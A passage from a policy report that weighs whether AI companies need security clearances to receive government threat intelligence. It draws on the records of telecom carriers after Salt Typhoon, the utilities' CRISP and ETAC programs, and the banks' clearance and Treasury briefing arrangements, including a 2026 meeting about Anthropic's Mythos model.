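A report that CISA commissioned in 2022 may be another candidate. According to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026), the report found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telecom networks, and CISA withheld it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argued that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. That is possible, but two former officials said the hackers did not get in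 through SS7, an old signaling protocol that the report identified as a weakness, though one of them said the hackers had used it for some early reconnaissance. The report was also unclassified, so giving more people clearances would not have released it.

General warnings did reach the carriers. In June 2022, *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Exploit Network Providers and Devices* (2022), an advisory from CISA and two other agencies that anyone could read without a clearance, warned that Chinese state hackers had compromised major telecom companies and were exploiting publicly known flaws. Yet Salt Typhoon also used known flaws, and a senior CISA official said that none of its methods appeared new or highly sophisticated, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). Some carriers may have patched their equipment in response to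 the warning and kept other intruders out, but the public record shows only the intrusions that succeeded.

So the public record supports the first and third explanations together. The government had no specific warning to share until 2024, and the carriers left basic weaknesses unfixed despite the general warnings it had already published. More clearances would not have helped with either problem. This weakens the first premise of the argument for giving AI companies clearances, that the government holds threat information the companies need and can't otherwise get. That premise was not true of the carriers in this case, although it may have been in others that remain secret.

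An official inquiry might have settled more of this. The Biden administration ordered a federal body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, to identify the failures, but the Trump administration dismissed the board's members before they could finish, according to Wikipedia's *Salt Typhoon*.

### Who was to blame, and what lawmakers proposed

Officials and carriers each said the other was falling short. The White House blamed the carriers' lack of basic security. Anne Neuberger, Sullivan's deputy for cybersecurity, said British officials had told her that with rules like theirs, "we would have found it faster", according to CyberScoop. Those officials were defending their own rules, but they did not claim the rules would have prevented the attack.

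By the end of 2024, Verizon said it had contained the incident, and AT&T said it could detect no state hackers in its networks "at this time". Both said the hackers had focused on a small number of people. Lumen said it no longer saw the attackers and that they had not accessed customer data. The White House still could not say for certain that the hackers were gone.

In June 2025, Senator Maria Cantwell asked AT&T and Verizon for documents proving that they had fixed the problems. In November, the FCC repealed the security rules it had introduced after the Salt Typhoon hack. Neither company had supplied the documents by a hearing that December, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*. In February 2026, Cantwell called for the two companies' chief executives to testify.

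That August a House committee found that three Chinese state carriers still had equipment and connections in the United States, years after regulators had begun to restrict them. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* that one of the carriers' networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. This doesn't show that the carrier took part in the hacking.

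In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill under which government and industry would write voluntary security practices for carriers within 18 months. Federal officials were still calling the group a threat (Starks 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). Congress has mainly debated whether to make carriers meet security standards, rather than how many of their staff can read classified information.

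### A new center without the government

On May 19, 2026, eight companies announced their own sharing body, the Communications Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or C2 ISAC. The founders are AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo, according to AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026). The companies' security chiefs make up the board. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the executive director, Valerie Moon, previously held senior posts at CISA and in the FBI's cyber division.

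The group presents itself as building on the work of the 1984 center, now called the National Coordinating Center for Communications. But IEEE ComSoc's *Analysis & Implications of the Communications Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Analysis Center* describes the group as open only to the private sector, and MeriTalk linked its creation to declining federal support for sharing threat information. Members can use the group to tell each other about newly discovered flaws and hackers' behavior.

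Such a body might have helped with Salt Typhoon, since a carrier that found the intrusion on its routers could have told the others where to look. But the body's members still depend on the government for anything classified.

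## Electric utilities: cleared executives and classified analysis of network data

Electric utilities benefit from classified information in two ways. Some of their chief executives and other senior staff hold clearances, so officials can brief them in person. Many utilities also send records of their network traffic to a government laboratory, which compares them with classified intelligence and returns warnings that people without clearances can read. The laboratory program has the stronger public record, because its operator says it reported a major Chinese hacking campaign seven months before the government and Microsoft disclosed it.

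### The council of chief executives

Chief executives from the electric industry prepare with the government for national disasters and attacks through the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council ("subsector" because the energy sector also includes oil and gas). Michael Ball, who runs the electricity industry's ISAC (the E-ISAC), described some of this work to a House subcommittee in *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure* (Ball, 2025). He said the industry has written response playbooks, planned communications that would survive a crisis and arranged for utilities to help each other after a cyberattack.

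The Energy Department sponsors clearances for these executives and other utility staff. Suppose the chief executive of Karen Dobbs's utility in Ohio has one. At a classified briefing, he learns that a foreign state is trying to get into the computers that control substations, and how the government found out. Unlike Dobbs, he has the authority to move money toward replacing old substation equipment and to agree with other chief executives at the briefing to lend staff to whichever company the hackers hit first.

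A cleared executive is less useful for finding the hackers, because he probably doesn't know which of the utility's computers to check and may not be allowed to tell the people who do.

### What section 215A requires

U.S. Congress (2015) added section 215A to the Federal Power Act through a transportation law. Under subsection (e), the Secretary of Energy "shall facilitate and, to the extent practicable, expedite" security clearances for key personnel at the companies the section covers. The stated purpose is to help them communicate with federal agencies about threats to the grid.

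The duty is stronger than the one in section 662, which requires DHS only to let people apply. The Secretary must help applicants and, where practicable, speed up the process. But the law does not guarantee anyone a clearance, and it sets no deadline or target number. It also leaves open who counts as "key personnel", so the Secretary could help a head of security or a control room manager as well as a chief executive.

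The duty covers companies that are subject to the section's requirements. These appear to be the organizations to which the Secretary can give emergency orders:

- NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, a nonprofit that writes and enforces reliability rules for the grid, and its regional counterparts
- owners, operators and users of the parts of the high-voltage grid whose loss would harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety
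- owners, operators and users of equipment that supplies power to certain facilities critical to national defense

A small town's utility that only distributes power locally may therefore fall outside the duty, unless it supplies one of those defense facilities.

Section 215A also provides for people without clearances, but only in an emergency. The president must first declare in writing a grid security emergency, which can be a cyberattack, electromagnetic pulse, solar storm or physical attack that is under way or imminent. The Secretary may then order utilities to take emergency measures for up to 15 days at a time, without a hearing if necessary, but must first consult the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council if there is time.

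Once the Secretary issues such an order, agencies must "provide temporary access to classified information" about the emergency to key personnel at the companies that must carry out the order. This is required only as far as is practicable and consistent with protecting secrets. An executive with no clearance might then learn why the government wants part of the grid shut down.

This provision is of little use for early warning because the duty begins only when the Secretary gives an order, and hackers who have hidden in a utility's network for a year might never prompt one.

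Section 215A also gives the government its own reason to clear utility staff. The government may need to order a utility to act at short notice, and an executive who understands the threat can carry out the order better. The government had a similar reason for bringing telephone carriers into its watch center.

### Too few people with clearances

Despite the law, utilities have complained that they have too few cleared staff and wait too long for clearances. Testimony to the Senate in 2017 described the delays. NERC also found a shortage of cleared utility staff after one of its national GridEx exercises. In these exercises, held every two years, utilities and agencies practice responding to combined cyber and physical attacks, and executives separately discuss the same crisis.

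NERC's president, Jim Robb, asked the government to declassify relevant threat information faster and to consider making clearances more widely available to the energy sector, according to Utility Dive. Of the two, only faster declassification would reach every utility, including those with no cleared staff.

NERC was well placed to notice a shortage because it runs the exercises and works with utilities every day. But a shortage during an exercise doesn't show that more cleared staff would have stopped a real intrusion. The industry's requests have also shifted. In December 2025 Ball asked Congress for legal authorization for a new threat center, money to bring more companies into the network monitoring program, and renewal of a 2015 law that protects companies when they share threat information, but not for more clearances.

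The American Public Power Association reports that in March 2026 NERC published its lessons from the latest exercise, held in November 2025. Earlier exercises had led the E-ISAC to review the council's emergency procedures and crisis communication tools.

### How CRISP works

The E-ISAC manages the network monitoring program, called the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), and the Energy Department developed its technology. The department belongs to the intelligence community, so it can compare a utility's data with classified reports that the utility may not see.

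If Dobbs's utility joined, the program would work roughly like this:

1. The utility installs a sensor, which the program calls an information sharing device, at the edge of its office network, where traffic passes to and from the internet.
2. The sensor sends data about that traffic to one of the Energy Department's national laboratories.
3. Analysts at the laboratory compare the data with classified intelligence, such as a list of internet addresses that a foreign hacking group uses. The list stays with the government.
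4. If they find a match, they write an unclassified warning that leaves out how the government knew about the address, and the utility receives it through the E-ISAC. One of Dobbs's technicians, who has no clearance, can read that a computer in the billing office contacted a suspicious address on Tuesday night. He can then disconnect the computer and examine it.
5. The E-ISAC removes anything that identifies the utility and posts the threat indicator on its secure portal, so that utilities outside CRISP can look for it too.

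The technician learns that a particular computer on his network may be compromised, which is the one fact he can use. A chief executive may learn far more about the hackers at a classified briefing without learning which of the company's computers may be compromised.

The warning can still tip off the hackers, for instance if several utilities block the same address on the same day. But officials have to release much less than if they gave every utility the full list.

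Analysts also search the combined data from many utilities for suspicious patterns. A strange connection that might look like a mistake at one utility would probably look suspicious if it appeared at ten in one week. Ball said these searches had found weaknesses that utilities then dealt with, though he gave no examples. CRISP also shares some classified information with cleared staff at participating utilities.

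CRISP's main weakness is that a sensor at the edge of the office network monitors only traffic that crosses that edge. E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026) describes CRISP as covering activity in companies' IT networks, which are separate from the control systems that open breakers and adjust the flow of power. A hacker already inside a control system may produce no traffic that the sensor can detect. The Department of Energy (2020) announced a pilot to add a second kind of sensor, called Essence, which inspects traffic on control systems and uses the physics of the grid to help spot an attack.

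### Who takes part, and who pays

CRISP quickly reached most American electricity customers, because a few dozen large companies serve most of them. *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities* (Behr, 2016) reported that several dozen large utilities, covering three-quarters of the population, had joined. According to Power Magazine, 26 utilities with 75% of customers were participating in CRISP as of a 2018 Energy Department plan. The department hoped to have 100 utilities by fiscal year 2021.

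By December 2025, participants served more than 90% of customers, according to Ball. He did not say how many utilities were participating, and there appears to be no recent public count, so it is hard to tell whether the department reached its goal of 100.

Coverage looks better when measured by customers than by companies. More than a thousand smaller utilities served the remaining quarter of the population in 2016, and Behr reported that they lacked the money or technical skills to take full part. By that count, the 26 utilities in the 2018 plan were less than 3% of all utilities. Ball pointed out that some small utilities serve facilities important to national defense in remote areas. A foreign government that wants to cut power to a particular military base will target the utility that serves it, however few customers that utility has.

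Participants pay a fee. Since 2018 the Energy Department has run a program, CRISP +30, that helps smaller utilities take part. Most of these are owned by their customers or by towns. Ball put the program's past funding at about $3 million a year. If the "30" is the number of utilities the department meant to add, that comes to about $100,000 a year for each, though some of the money may go to other things. That is a small sum for a large utility, but a town utility might have to choose between paying it and hiring a security specialist.

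A small utility also needs staff who can examine the computer identified in a warning, and a subsidy for the sensor doesn't help much without them. Utilities outside CRISP can get indicators from it through the E-ISAC, which has more than 1,900 member and partner organizations, but they have to search their own networks for those indicators.

In 2018 the department also began a pilot for oil and gas companies. By 2026 CRISP was open to them and to some organizations that support the energy industry.

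### What CRISP has found

The best public example is Volt Typhoon, the Chinese hacking campaign that Sullivan described to telecom executives in the fall of 2023. The hackers had been active since mid-2021. According to Ball, CRISP began reporting on them to the Energy Department and participating utilities in October 2022, more than a year later. CISA and Microsoft did not publish their findings until May 2023, so the participating utilities had seven months' notice that other companies did not get.

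Volt Typhoon seems like the kind of campaign CRISP could catch. The hackers send their traffic through hijacked routers in homes and small offices. Once inside a network, they mostly use administrative tools that are already there, so ordinary antivirus software has little to detect. But their traffic still has to enter and leave the network, and an analyst who knows which routers they have hijacked might recognize it.

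Ball did not say whether the analysts found the hackers this way, or whether they needed classified intelligence. They might have found the hackers by comparing traffic from many utilities. If so, a private company or an ISAC could do similar work without classified information, and the case would be weak evidence for the value of government intelligence.

Ball said the early report allowed utilities to take "proactive mitigations", but he did not name a utility that removed the hackers or changed its defenses as a result. He also runs the organization that manages CRISP, and in the same testimony he asked Congress for money for it. His account is still more specific than anything public about the carriers' watch center, because he names the campaign and gives a date.

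So CRISP gives some support to the first two premises of the argument from precedent. The government and its laboratory may have had information that utilities lacked, and the utilities may have defended themselves better after receiving it. But CRISP's warnings mostly go to people without clearances, so the program is better evidence for sharing what the government learns from classified information than for clearing more company staff to read it.

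Ball also told Congress that no cyberattack had ever caused a power outage in North America. That does not show that either program works. Volt Typhoon apparently aims to keep its access for later use, so we would expect no outages even if it had got into many utilities.

Utilities also have to follow security rules, which would complicate the comparison in any case. Mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid cover areas such as controlling access to computers, fixing known flaws, training staff and recovering from attacks. NERC enforces them with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The carriers that Salt Typhoon broke into had left known flaws unpatched. If utilities turn out to have fewer intrusions than carriers, the rules may explain more of the difference than the briefings or the sensors do.

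When NERC sends utilities one of its more serious types of security alert, it can also require them to report their progress on the fixes. To keep companies willing to share information, the E-ISAC is organizationally separate from NERC's enforcement staff, although both are part of NERC.

### Complaints about speed and usefulness

Some people in the industry think the warnings arrive too slowly, or that there are too many of them. A company that receives hundreds of indicators a day may miss an important one. In Utility Dive's report on recommendations from the National Commission on Grid Resilience, a speaker named Wallace said that sharing should be automated and happen in real time, and that utilities "don't need more information, they need better resolution" on what is already available.

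CRISP partly addresses this complaint, because it can alert a utility to suspicious traffic on the utility's own network. The 2018 plan described near-real-time data sharing and machine-to-machine warnings. The E-ISAC now also runs an automated feed of indicators that members can connect to their security tools. In urgent cases it holds a phone call with its members, often within hours, as it did after the government and Microsoft published a report on Volt Typhoon.

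These improvements speed up the last part of the process. They don't make officials any quicker to decide that a piece of intelligence is safe to release, and that was the delay Robb complained about.

Utilities also have to trust the E-ISAC enough to use it. Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to recommend a national cyber strategy, and the commission's successor found that utilities' relationships with the E-ISAC were weaker than they could be, according to RTO Insider. A utility with a weak relationship gets less from the program, and if it doesn't report a suspicious event, the analysts also have less to compare.

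### The Energy Threat Analysis Center

The Energy Department has since built a center that combines features of the briefings and the monitoring program. The department's *Energy Threat Analysis Center* describes it as a partnership in which government and company experts analyze threats together. The department's cybersecurity office leads the center, with help from the department's intelligence office and five national laboratories.

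The center, known as ETAC, began as a pilot in April 2023 and moved to regular operations in October 2024, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department's 'ETAC' cyber threat center goes operational*. Its partners meet regularly in classified and unclassified settings. They have worked on problems with suppliers, weaknesses in control systems and threats arising from Russia's war in Ukraine.

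Companies bring knowledge that intelligence analysts often lack. For example, an analyst may know that hackers have stolen the manual for a certain relay, a device that trips a circuit breaker when something goes wrong. A utility engineer can explain whether tampering with that relay would black out a street or a city. Companies also help shape what the intelligence agencies look for, which could address the complaint in the Council on Foreign Relations brief that much government intelligence was irrelevant to companies.

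ETAC is growing in 2026, but its authorizing legislation and its new building are both unfinished. On June 29 the House passed a bill that would authorize $10 million a year for it through 2031, according to Ripon Advance's *House passes Evans bill to strengthen energy cybersecurity defenses* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate. In August the department broke ground in Colorado on a building for the center (Department of Energy, 2026). The building is meant to let company and government staff work side by side, much as carriers' employees did in the watch center.

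There is not yet much public evidence of what ETAC has achieved. The department is asking companies whether its reports are timely, relevant and useful in their operations.

### What an AI company would have to hand over

An AI company could use both kinds of access. A clearance would suit a chief executive deciding whether to spend heavily on protecting model weights, or whether to delay opening a data center until it is more secure. A scheme like CRISP would suit the people looking for intrusions, most of whom would not need clearances.

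To join such a scheme, the company would have to give a government laboratory a continuous record of traffic between its network and the outside world. The record's sensitivity would depend on where the company put the sensors.

| Where the sensor sits | What it might catch | What the record would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and research networks | Contact with servers that foreign hackers use | Which outside firms and services the company deals with |
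| Systems that store model weights | An unusually large transfer to an outside address | When and where the company moves its models |
| Systems that serve customers | Foreign hackers using the product through known addresses | Who uses the product, and when |

An AI company's staff and research networks are the closest match to a utility's office network. Sensors around the model weights might be even more valuable, because the files are so large that copying them out quickly would create a lot of traffic. A thief could still avoid detection by sending them out slowly, or through an address that isn't on any agency's list. Some of the systems may also be in data centers that belong to another company, which would have to agree to the sensors.

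Customer traffic is much harder for an AI company to share. A utility can join CRISP without telling the government when each household uses electricity. An AI company's customers reach its product over the internet, so connection records could show which law firms, journalists and foreign businesses use it, even if the records contained none of their questions. The company could leave out the systems that customers connect to, but the laboratory analyzing the data would then be less likely to spot state hackers who use the product as ordinary customers.

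A scheme to find people trying to build biological weapons would need still more data. The company could tell little about what a user wanted from network addresses alone, so it might have to hand over account details or parts of conversations for comparison with classified intelligence about suspects. Utilities join CRISP to find intruders in their own networks and do not hand over their customers' private communications, so it is not a precedent for that kind of sharing.

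Some of the terms utilities have could carry over to AI companies. Participants in CRISP keep ownership of their data, and the E-ISAC does not pass on information that identifies a company without that company's consent. Section 215A also exempts designated sensitive information about the grid from public records requests, and protects companies from lawsuits for sharing it under the section's rules. AI companies would probably want similar protections before installing sensors, and a clear answer on whether regulators or prosecutors could use the data.

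An AI company would be harder to keep anonymous than a utility. When the E-ISAC tells its members that hackers have broken into a large utility, it could be any of dozens. There are only a handful of frontier AI companies, so the others could often guess which one had been hit. The small number would also let a scheme cover all of them quickly, and each could easily afford a fee that a town utility could not.

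## Banks: Treasury nominations and a shared classified suite

The Treasury nominates bank staff for security clearances and arranges for them to meet intelligence officers, much as the Energy Department does for utilities. Since 2024, these meetings have taken place in a secure suite in Washington. Banks gained wider access to classified information after a long series of attacks on their websites in 2012 and 2013.

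### Clearances for a day

In September 2012 hackers began flooding the servers of Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and other institutions with junk traffic, and customers could not bank online. The attacks continued on and off for most of a year. An Iranian group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters claimed responsibility. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Denial of service attacks against U.S. banks in 2012–2013*, the press reported that American intelligence saw the attacks as a response to sanctions on Iran. Seven Iranians linked to the Revolutionary Guard later faced charges.

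In April 2013 the FBI brought bank security officers and others to more than 40 of its field offices for a classified video conference about the investigation. The FBI gave scores of bank executives one-day clearances, Carrier Management (2013) reported. Richard McFeely, the FBI official who oversaw cyber cases, said the conference was about "who was behind the keyboards", but he would not say what the banks had learned. He also admitted that the bureau had been "terrible" at updating the companies that hackers attacked.

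Knowing who is sending junk traffic may help a bank executive decide how much to spend on defenses, since a government angry about sanctions could keep going for longer than a gang that wants money. It doesn't help the bank filter the traffic out. There seems to be no public account of a bank doing anything differently after the conference.

The FBI and DHS also sent 129 countries a list of 130,000 internet addresses that the attackers had used. Many of the addresses belonged to computers the hackers had infected, and FBI officials said the bulletins had helped other countries clean some of them. The list probably did more to reduce the traffic than the conference did, and it was shared too widely to be much of a secret.

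### What the financial ISAC does with secrets

The financial industry's ISAC, FS-ISAC, dates from 1999. It grew from 68 members in 2004 to more than 5,000 by 2015 (Garcia 2015, *Testimony of Gregory T. Garcia*). It emails alerts to members, lets them report attacks anonymously and holds regular calls about new threats. Many members are small banks and credit unions that are unlikely to have cleared staff, so nearly everything FS-ISAC sends them has to be unclassified.

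A few people handled the classified information. In 2015 the industry and the Treasury had staff with Top Secret clearances and access to compartmented intelligence in the DHS watch center, where the telecom carriers also had people. FS-ISAC and the sector coordinating council also worked with the government to get clearances for key people at financial companies. Garcia, who ran the council, told Congress that officials had used these clearances to brief the industry on new threats, and that the briefings had provided "useful information" for putting security controls in place. He was speaking for the industry and gave no example.

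### The largest banks' own analysis center

In 2016 the chief executives of eight of the largest banks, including Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and State Street, set up the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center. FS-ISAC (2016) said the center would study cyber risks to the financial system as a whole. While FS-ISAC might warn its members about a malicious file, the new center could study what would happen if hackers corrupted the records of a bank that settles trades for all the others. CyberScoop reported that the center was meant for companies that DHS had designated as especially critical to the banking system.

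Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity panel, wrote in a letter to CISA that the companies contributed their knowledge of how their systems work, and the government could provide clearances and sensitive information (House Homeland Security Committee, 2023).

Two years after the center opened, the exchange of intelligence was still limited. Borghard (2018), in *Protecting Financial Institutions Against Cyber Threats*, found that classified briefings were irregular and that tear lines, the parts of intelligence reports written for wider release, sometimes came with little context. Few people at the critical companies had the right clearances. The rules for defense contractors did not suit the largest banks well, because they operate worldwide and employ foreign nationals. DHS was responsible for sponsoring a set number of people at the critical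 companies, but progress was slow.

Borghard also argued that the agencies did not know enough about banks to collect the right intelligence. An analyst who has never heard of the software a bank uses to move payments won't notice when foreign hackers start to study it. She wanted bank and government analysts to work side by side. Some financial companies had already taken a small step in that direction through a pilot called Project Indigo, in which they reportedly gave U.S. Cyber Command data about state hackers. But she warned that closer ties could lead foreign governments to see American banks as an arm of the U.S. government and feel freer to attack them.

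By 2021 the center had a method for teaching the intelligence agencies about its members. Its intelligence director, Chris Button, described the method at a conference covered in AFCEA's *Bridging the Gap Between the IC and Private Assets of National Importance*. A committee first picked out the functions that mattered most to the country. The center's analysts then worked out which systems, software and hardware each function depended on, and explained these dependencies to the agencies so that they could watch for threats to them. The center protected its members' sensitive details, for example by removing names. This work might have addressed Borghard's complaint that the agencies knew too little about banks, but Button did not describe a warning that resulted from it.

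The center split from its parent in October 2020, as FS-ISAC's *FSARC to become ARC and expand focus on resiliency* (2020) announced. It became the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk (ARC) and took in large electric utilities, which left at the end of 2022 to work with the Energy Department's new threat center, ETAC.

In 2023 CISA told financial companies in writing that it intended to alter ARC's facility clearance. By August it appeared to have changed its mind and granted the clearance. Garbarino did not explain the legal basis for it, although a company normally needs a classified contract, or the prospect of one, to qualify. One American nonprofit is presumably easier to clear than eight global banks, so other multinational companies might avoid separate foreign ownership reviews by using a shared body. Garbarino wrote that ARC's model had "proven effective", but he cited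 no attack that it had helped to stop.

### The office that nominates bankers

The Treasury's Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection (OCCIP) handles the department's daily work as the sector agency for finance. It had about 30 staff in October 2024, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Roles and Responsibilities of the Sector Risk Management Agency* (2024). The office sends warnings, works with financial regulators and helps coordinate responses to major incidents. It also chooses people at financial companies to nominate for clearances under Executive Order 13549, the 2010 order behind the DHS program.

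These clearances are typically at the Secret level. In 2024 President Biden told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize reporting threats to critical infrastructure at the lowest possible classification. National Mortgage News' *Biden orders spy agencies to share more cyber-threat intel with banks* pointed out that this would let more banks use the clearances their staff already had.

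### Inside the Treasury suite

In March 2023 the Treasury was setting up a center where financial companies could exchange classified and unclassified information with the government, according to *Testimony of Heather Hogsett* (2023), given on behalf of the largest banks. The center opened in 2024, a few blocks from the White House, as the Treasury Cyber Collaboration Suite, or T-Suite. The Treasury's *2024 U.S. Government Programs and Services for Financial Sector Security and Resiliency* (2024) describes it as a single space for Treasury staff, intelligence agencies and cleared industry representatives.

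The Treasury's own intelligence office, the Office of Intelligence and Analysis, runs the suite. OCCIP is a partner but belongs to a different part of the department. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Cyber Collaboration Suite (T-Suite)* lists six services:

| Service | What it offers a financial company |
|---|---|
| Standing engagements | Regular briefings and weekly meetings about intelligence |
| Information needs discussions | A chance to tell analysts what the industry needs to know |
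| Targeted notifications | A quick warning to one company about a threat |
| Executive briefings | An overview of threats for visiting senior leaders |
| Topical programs | Occasional events on a single subject |
| Ad hoc engagements | Answers to a company's questions, or a one-to-one talk with an analyst |

Suppose an intelligence agency learns that foreign hackers are studying the software a bank in Charlotte uses for wire transfers. An officer at the suite calls in the bank's cleared security chief, who can say at once whether the bank runs the version that interests the hackers. She can't tell her technicians how the agency found out, but she can tell the officer that the technicians need only the version number and the name of the faulty component, which may be much easier to release than the whole report. Borghard had recommended side-by-side work partly for this reason.

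A bank's security chief has to travel to Washington to use the suite, unless the bank keeps someone there. In October 2024 the Treasury still described hosting cleared industry staff at the suite as a plan. It now says on its website that the suite brings cleared industry partners and officials together, but there seems to be no public figure for how many banks take part or how often they meet. The Treasury also holds unclassified meetings at the suite, so a visit doesn't necessarily involve classified information.

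### Project Fortress and a late Friday email

The suite opened in 2024. In May of that year, the Treasury introduced Project Fortress, a package of security help for banks. Two failures had shown that email and occasional briefings were too slow.

A 2023 attack on the New York arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China disrupted trading in U.S. government debt. The hackers used three flaws that American officials had already heard about, a person familiar with the matter told CNN. In early 2024, the Treasury learned of a threat to financial institutions and emailed them an alert late on the Friday of a holiday weekend. Many banks did not get it until Tuesday, and by then the threat had affected more than 30 institutions, according to *Fortifying the financial sector from cyber threats* (Williams, 2024).

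More clearances would not have fixed the second failure. The Treasury was allowed to email the warning, but it needed a way to make sure someone acted on it over the weekend. A phone call would have worked, even if nobody at the other end had a clearance. The first failure is harder to judge because CNN's source did not say whether the information about the flaws was classified.

The main part of Project Fortress is an automated feed that sends threat indicators directly to banks' security systems. The indicators come from the Treasury, other agencies, foreign partners, the banks themselves and an Energy Department national laboratory. Todd Conklin, then the Treasury's senior cyber official, said the feed removed the delay caused by people and email. In October 2024, only banks that subscribed to the internet company Cloudflare could use the feed, and the Treasury was looking for a second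 provider.

The other tool is a free CISA service that scans a bank's internet-facing systems for known flaws and sends the bank a weekly report. The Treasury gets a monthly summary of common problems, but regulators don't see which bank has which flaw.

Conklin presented the suite to bankers along with these tools, but the suite and the tools probably serve different banks. Some of the largest institutions spend more than $1 billion a year on security and can easily send a cleared analyst to Washington, while a community bank is more likely to benefit from the feed and the scans.

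### What the 2026 audit covers, and what it leaves out

The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury’s Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (March 2026) has the best public numbers on OCCIP's work. The audit was published under the 2015 law on sharing threat information and covers 2023 and 2024.

OCCIP made 308 nominations for clearances in those two years. It can't grant clearances itself, and the auditors did not report how many of the nominees got one. The average of 154 a year is 28% of the 550 nominations that CISA expected annually for the whole private sector program. The comparison is rough because 550 is an estimate, but finance is probably one of the program's heaviest users.

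The auditors also reviewed 118 circulars, notices and reports that OCCIP had sent out, and found nothing classified in them. OCCIP had still restricted their sharing, limiting 110 to the recipients' own organizations and clients and the other eight to the industry.

The audit states that OCCIP "does not share classified information" with other organizations, but it provides no evidence on whether the hundreds of bankers the Treasury put through background checks received classified information from other sources. The auditors examined OCCIP, the department's privacy office, and the center that defends the Treasury's own networks. They did not examine the Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which runs the suite where the Treasury says it shares classified information with the industry. People whom OCCIP nominated may have heard classified briefings there or from other agencies.

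The same intelligence office also supplies OCCIP with declassified information. A banker with a clearance might therefore hear about a threat at the suite, while a colleague without one reads about part of it in an OCCIP notice. The value of the clearance depends on how much more the cleared banker learns, which nobody outside the government can say.

The auditors judged that the Treasury had shared information adequately and on time. They checked whether staff had followed procedures, but not whether any bank had used a warning to stop an attack. One notice suggests that holidays still caused delays. The Treasury's network defenders passed OCCIP a warning on December 30, 2024, nearly eight months after the automated feed began, and OCCIP sent the resulting notice to financial companies on January 3. The auditors did not say how urgent the warning was.

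The network defenders complained that some of the threat reports they received were "inaccurate, sloppy and/or unspecific", and said that some supposed threats had turned out to be harmless when they investigated. A bank that receives more information from the government also risks wasting time on bad leads.

### How digital asset companies joined

In April 2026 the Treasury extended its threat information to companies that deal in digital assets such as Bitcoin. Eligible American companies and industry groups can get the same information that OCCIP regularly sends to traditional financial institutions for free, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Launches Cybersecurity Information Sharing Initiative for the Digital Asset Industry*. The industry had lost billions of dollars, and a presidential working group had recommended the change.

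The Treasury sets the criteria, and an interested company writes to OCCIP. But MeriTalk noted that it was unclear what the criteria were, so a company could not easily tell whether it would qualify.

The announcement does not mention clearances or the suite. If OCCIP's products are still unclassified, as they were in 2023 and 2024, the new recipients don't need clearances to read them. The Treasury could open unclassified sharing to a whole industry with one announcement, but it has to nominate people for clearances one at a time. Companies that join this way may later get some of their staff nominated, since they will know whom to ask.

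An AI program could start the same way, with unclassified warnings sent to every company that meets published criteria. But unlike AI companies, digital asset companies already had a sector agency with a staff, a set of products and a mailing list, because the Treasury regarded them as part of the financial sector.

### The meeting about Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several of the largest banks to the Treasury at short notice to warn them about Mythos, a new Anthropic model. Anthropic had said Mythos could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to, and had released it to only a few companies. The White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model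 Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

Bessent and Powell summoned bank chief executives, including those of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. The bankers' names come from unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

None of these accounts describes the briefing as classified, though officials may have said something that has not come out. The main facts were not secret, since Anthropic had published examples of what the model could do and had discussed its abilities with American officials before releasing it. By that Friday the Bank of Canada had also met with Canada's major banks about the same risk. The Washington meeting may have mattered mostly because the Treasury secretary and the Fed chair called it together. A chief executive who would have left Anthropic's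 technical report to the security staff is likely to pay attention when those two officials raise the subject.

Anthropic had given JPMorgan and other companies access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, a program for securing important systems before similar models become widely available. The bank could use the model to look for flaws in its own software and fix them, which was probably more useful than the briefing.

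A private meeting also reaches few people. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* counted five bank chiefs at the briefing and proposed a set procedure for future briefings. Smaller banks use the same browsers and operating systems as Citigroup, and a warning based on public facts could have gone to all of them through FS-ISAC the same day.

When the FBI briefed the banks in 2013, the government had secret information that the companies needed. With Mythos, an AI company knew about the danger first, and the government passed the warning on. The meeting therefore doesn't show that AI companies need clearances to learn what their own products can do, though they might need them to learn who else has the same capabilities. If the NSA found that a foreign intelligence service had a comparable model, or was already using one of the flaws that Mythos had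 discovered, Anthropic would have good reason to want to know, but it could get the classified details only through someone authorized to receive them.

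## Ways to warn people who hold no clearance

The government can tell a company about a secret threat without clearing anyone who works there. Officials can admit a person to a single briefing, rewrite a report to reveal less, declassify it, send out only the technical details, or disclose it in an emergency. The first premise of the argument from precedent is that companies needed information they could not get in unclassified form. That premise fails wherever one of these methods would have worked as well as a clearance.

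### One report, five versions

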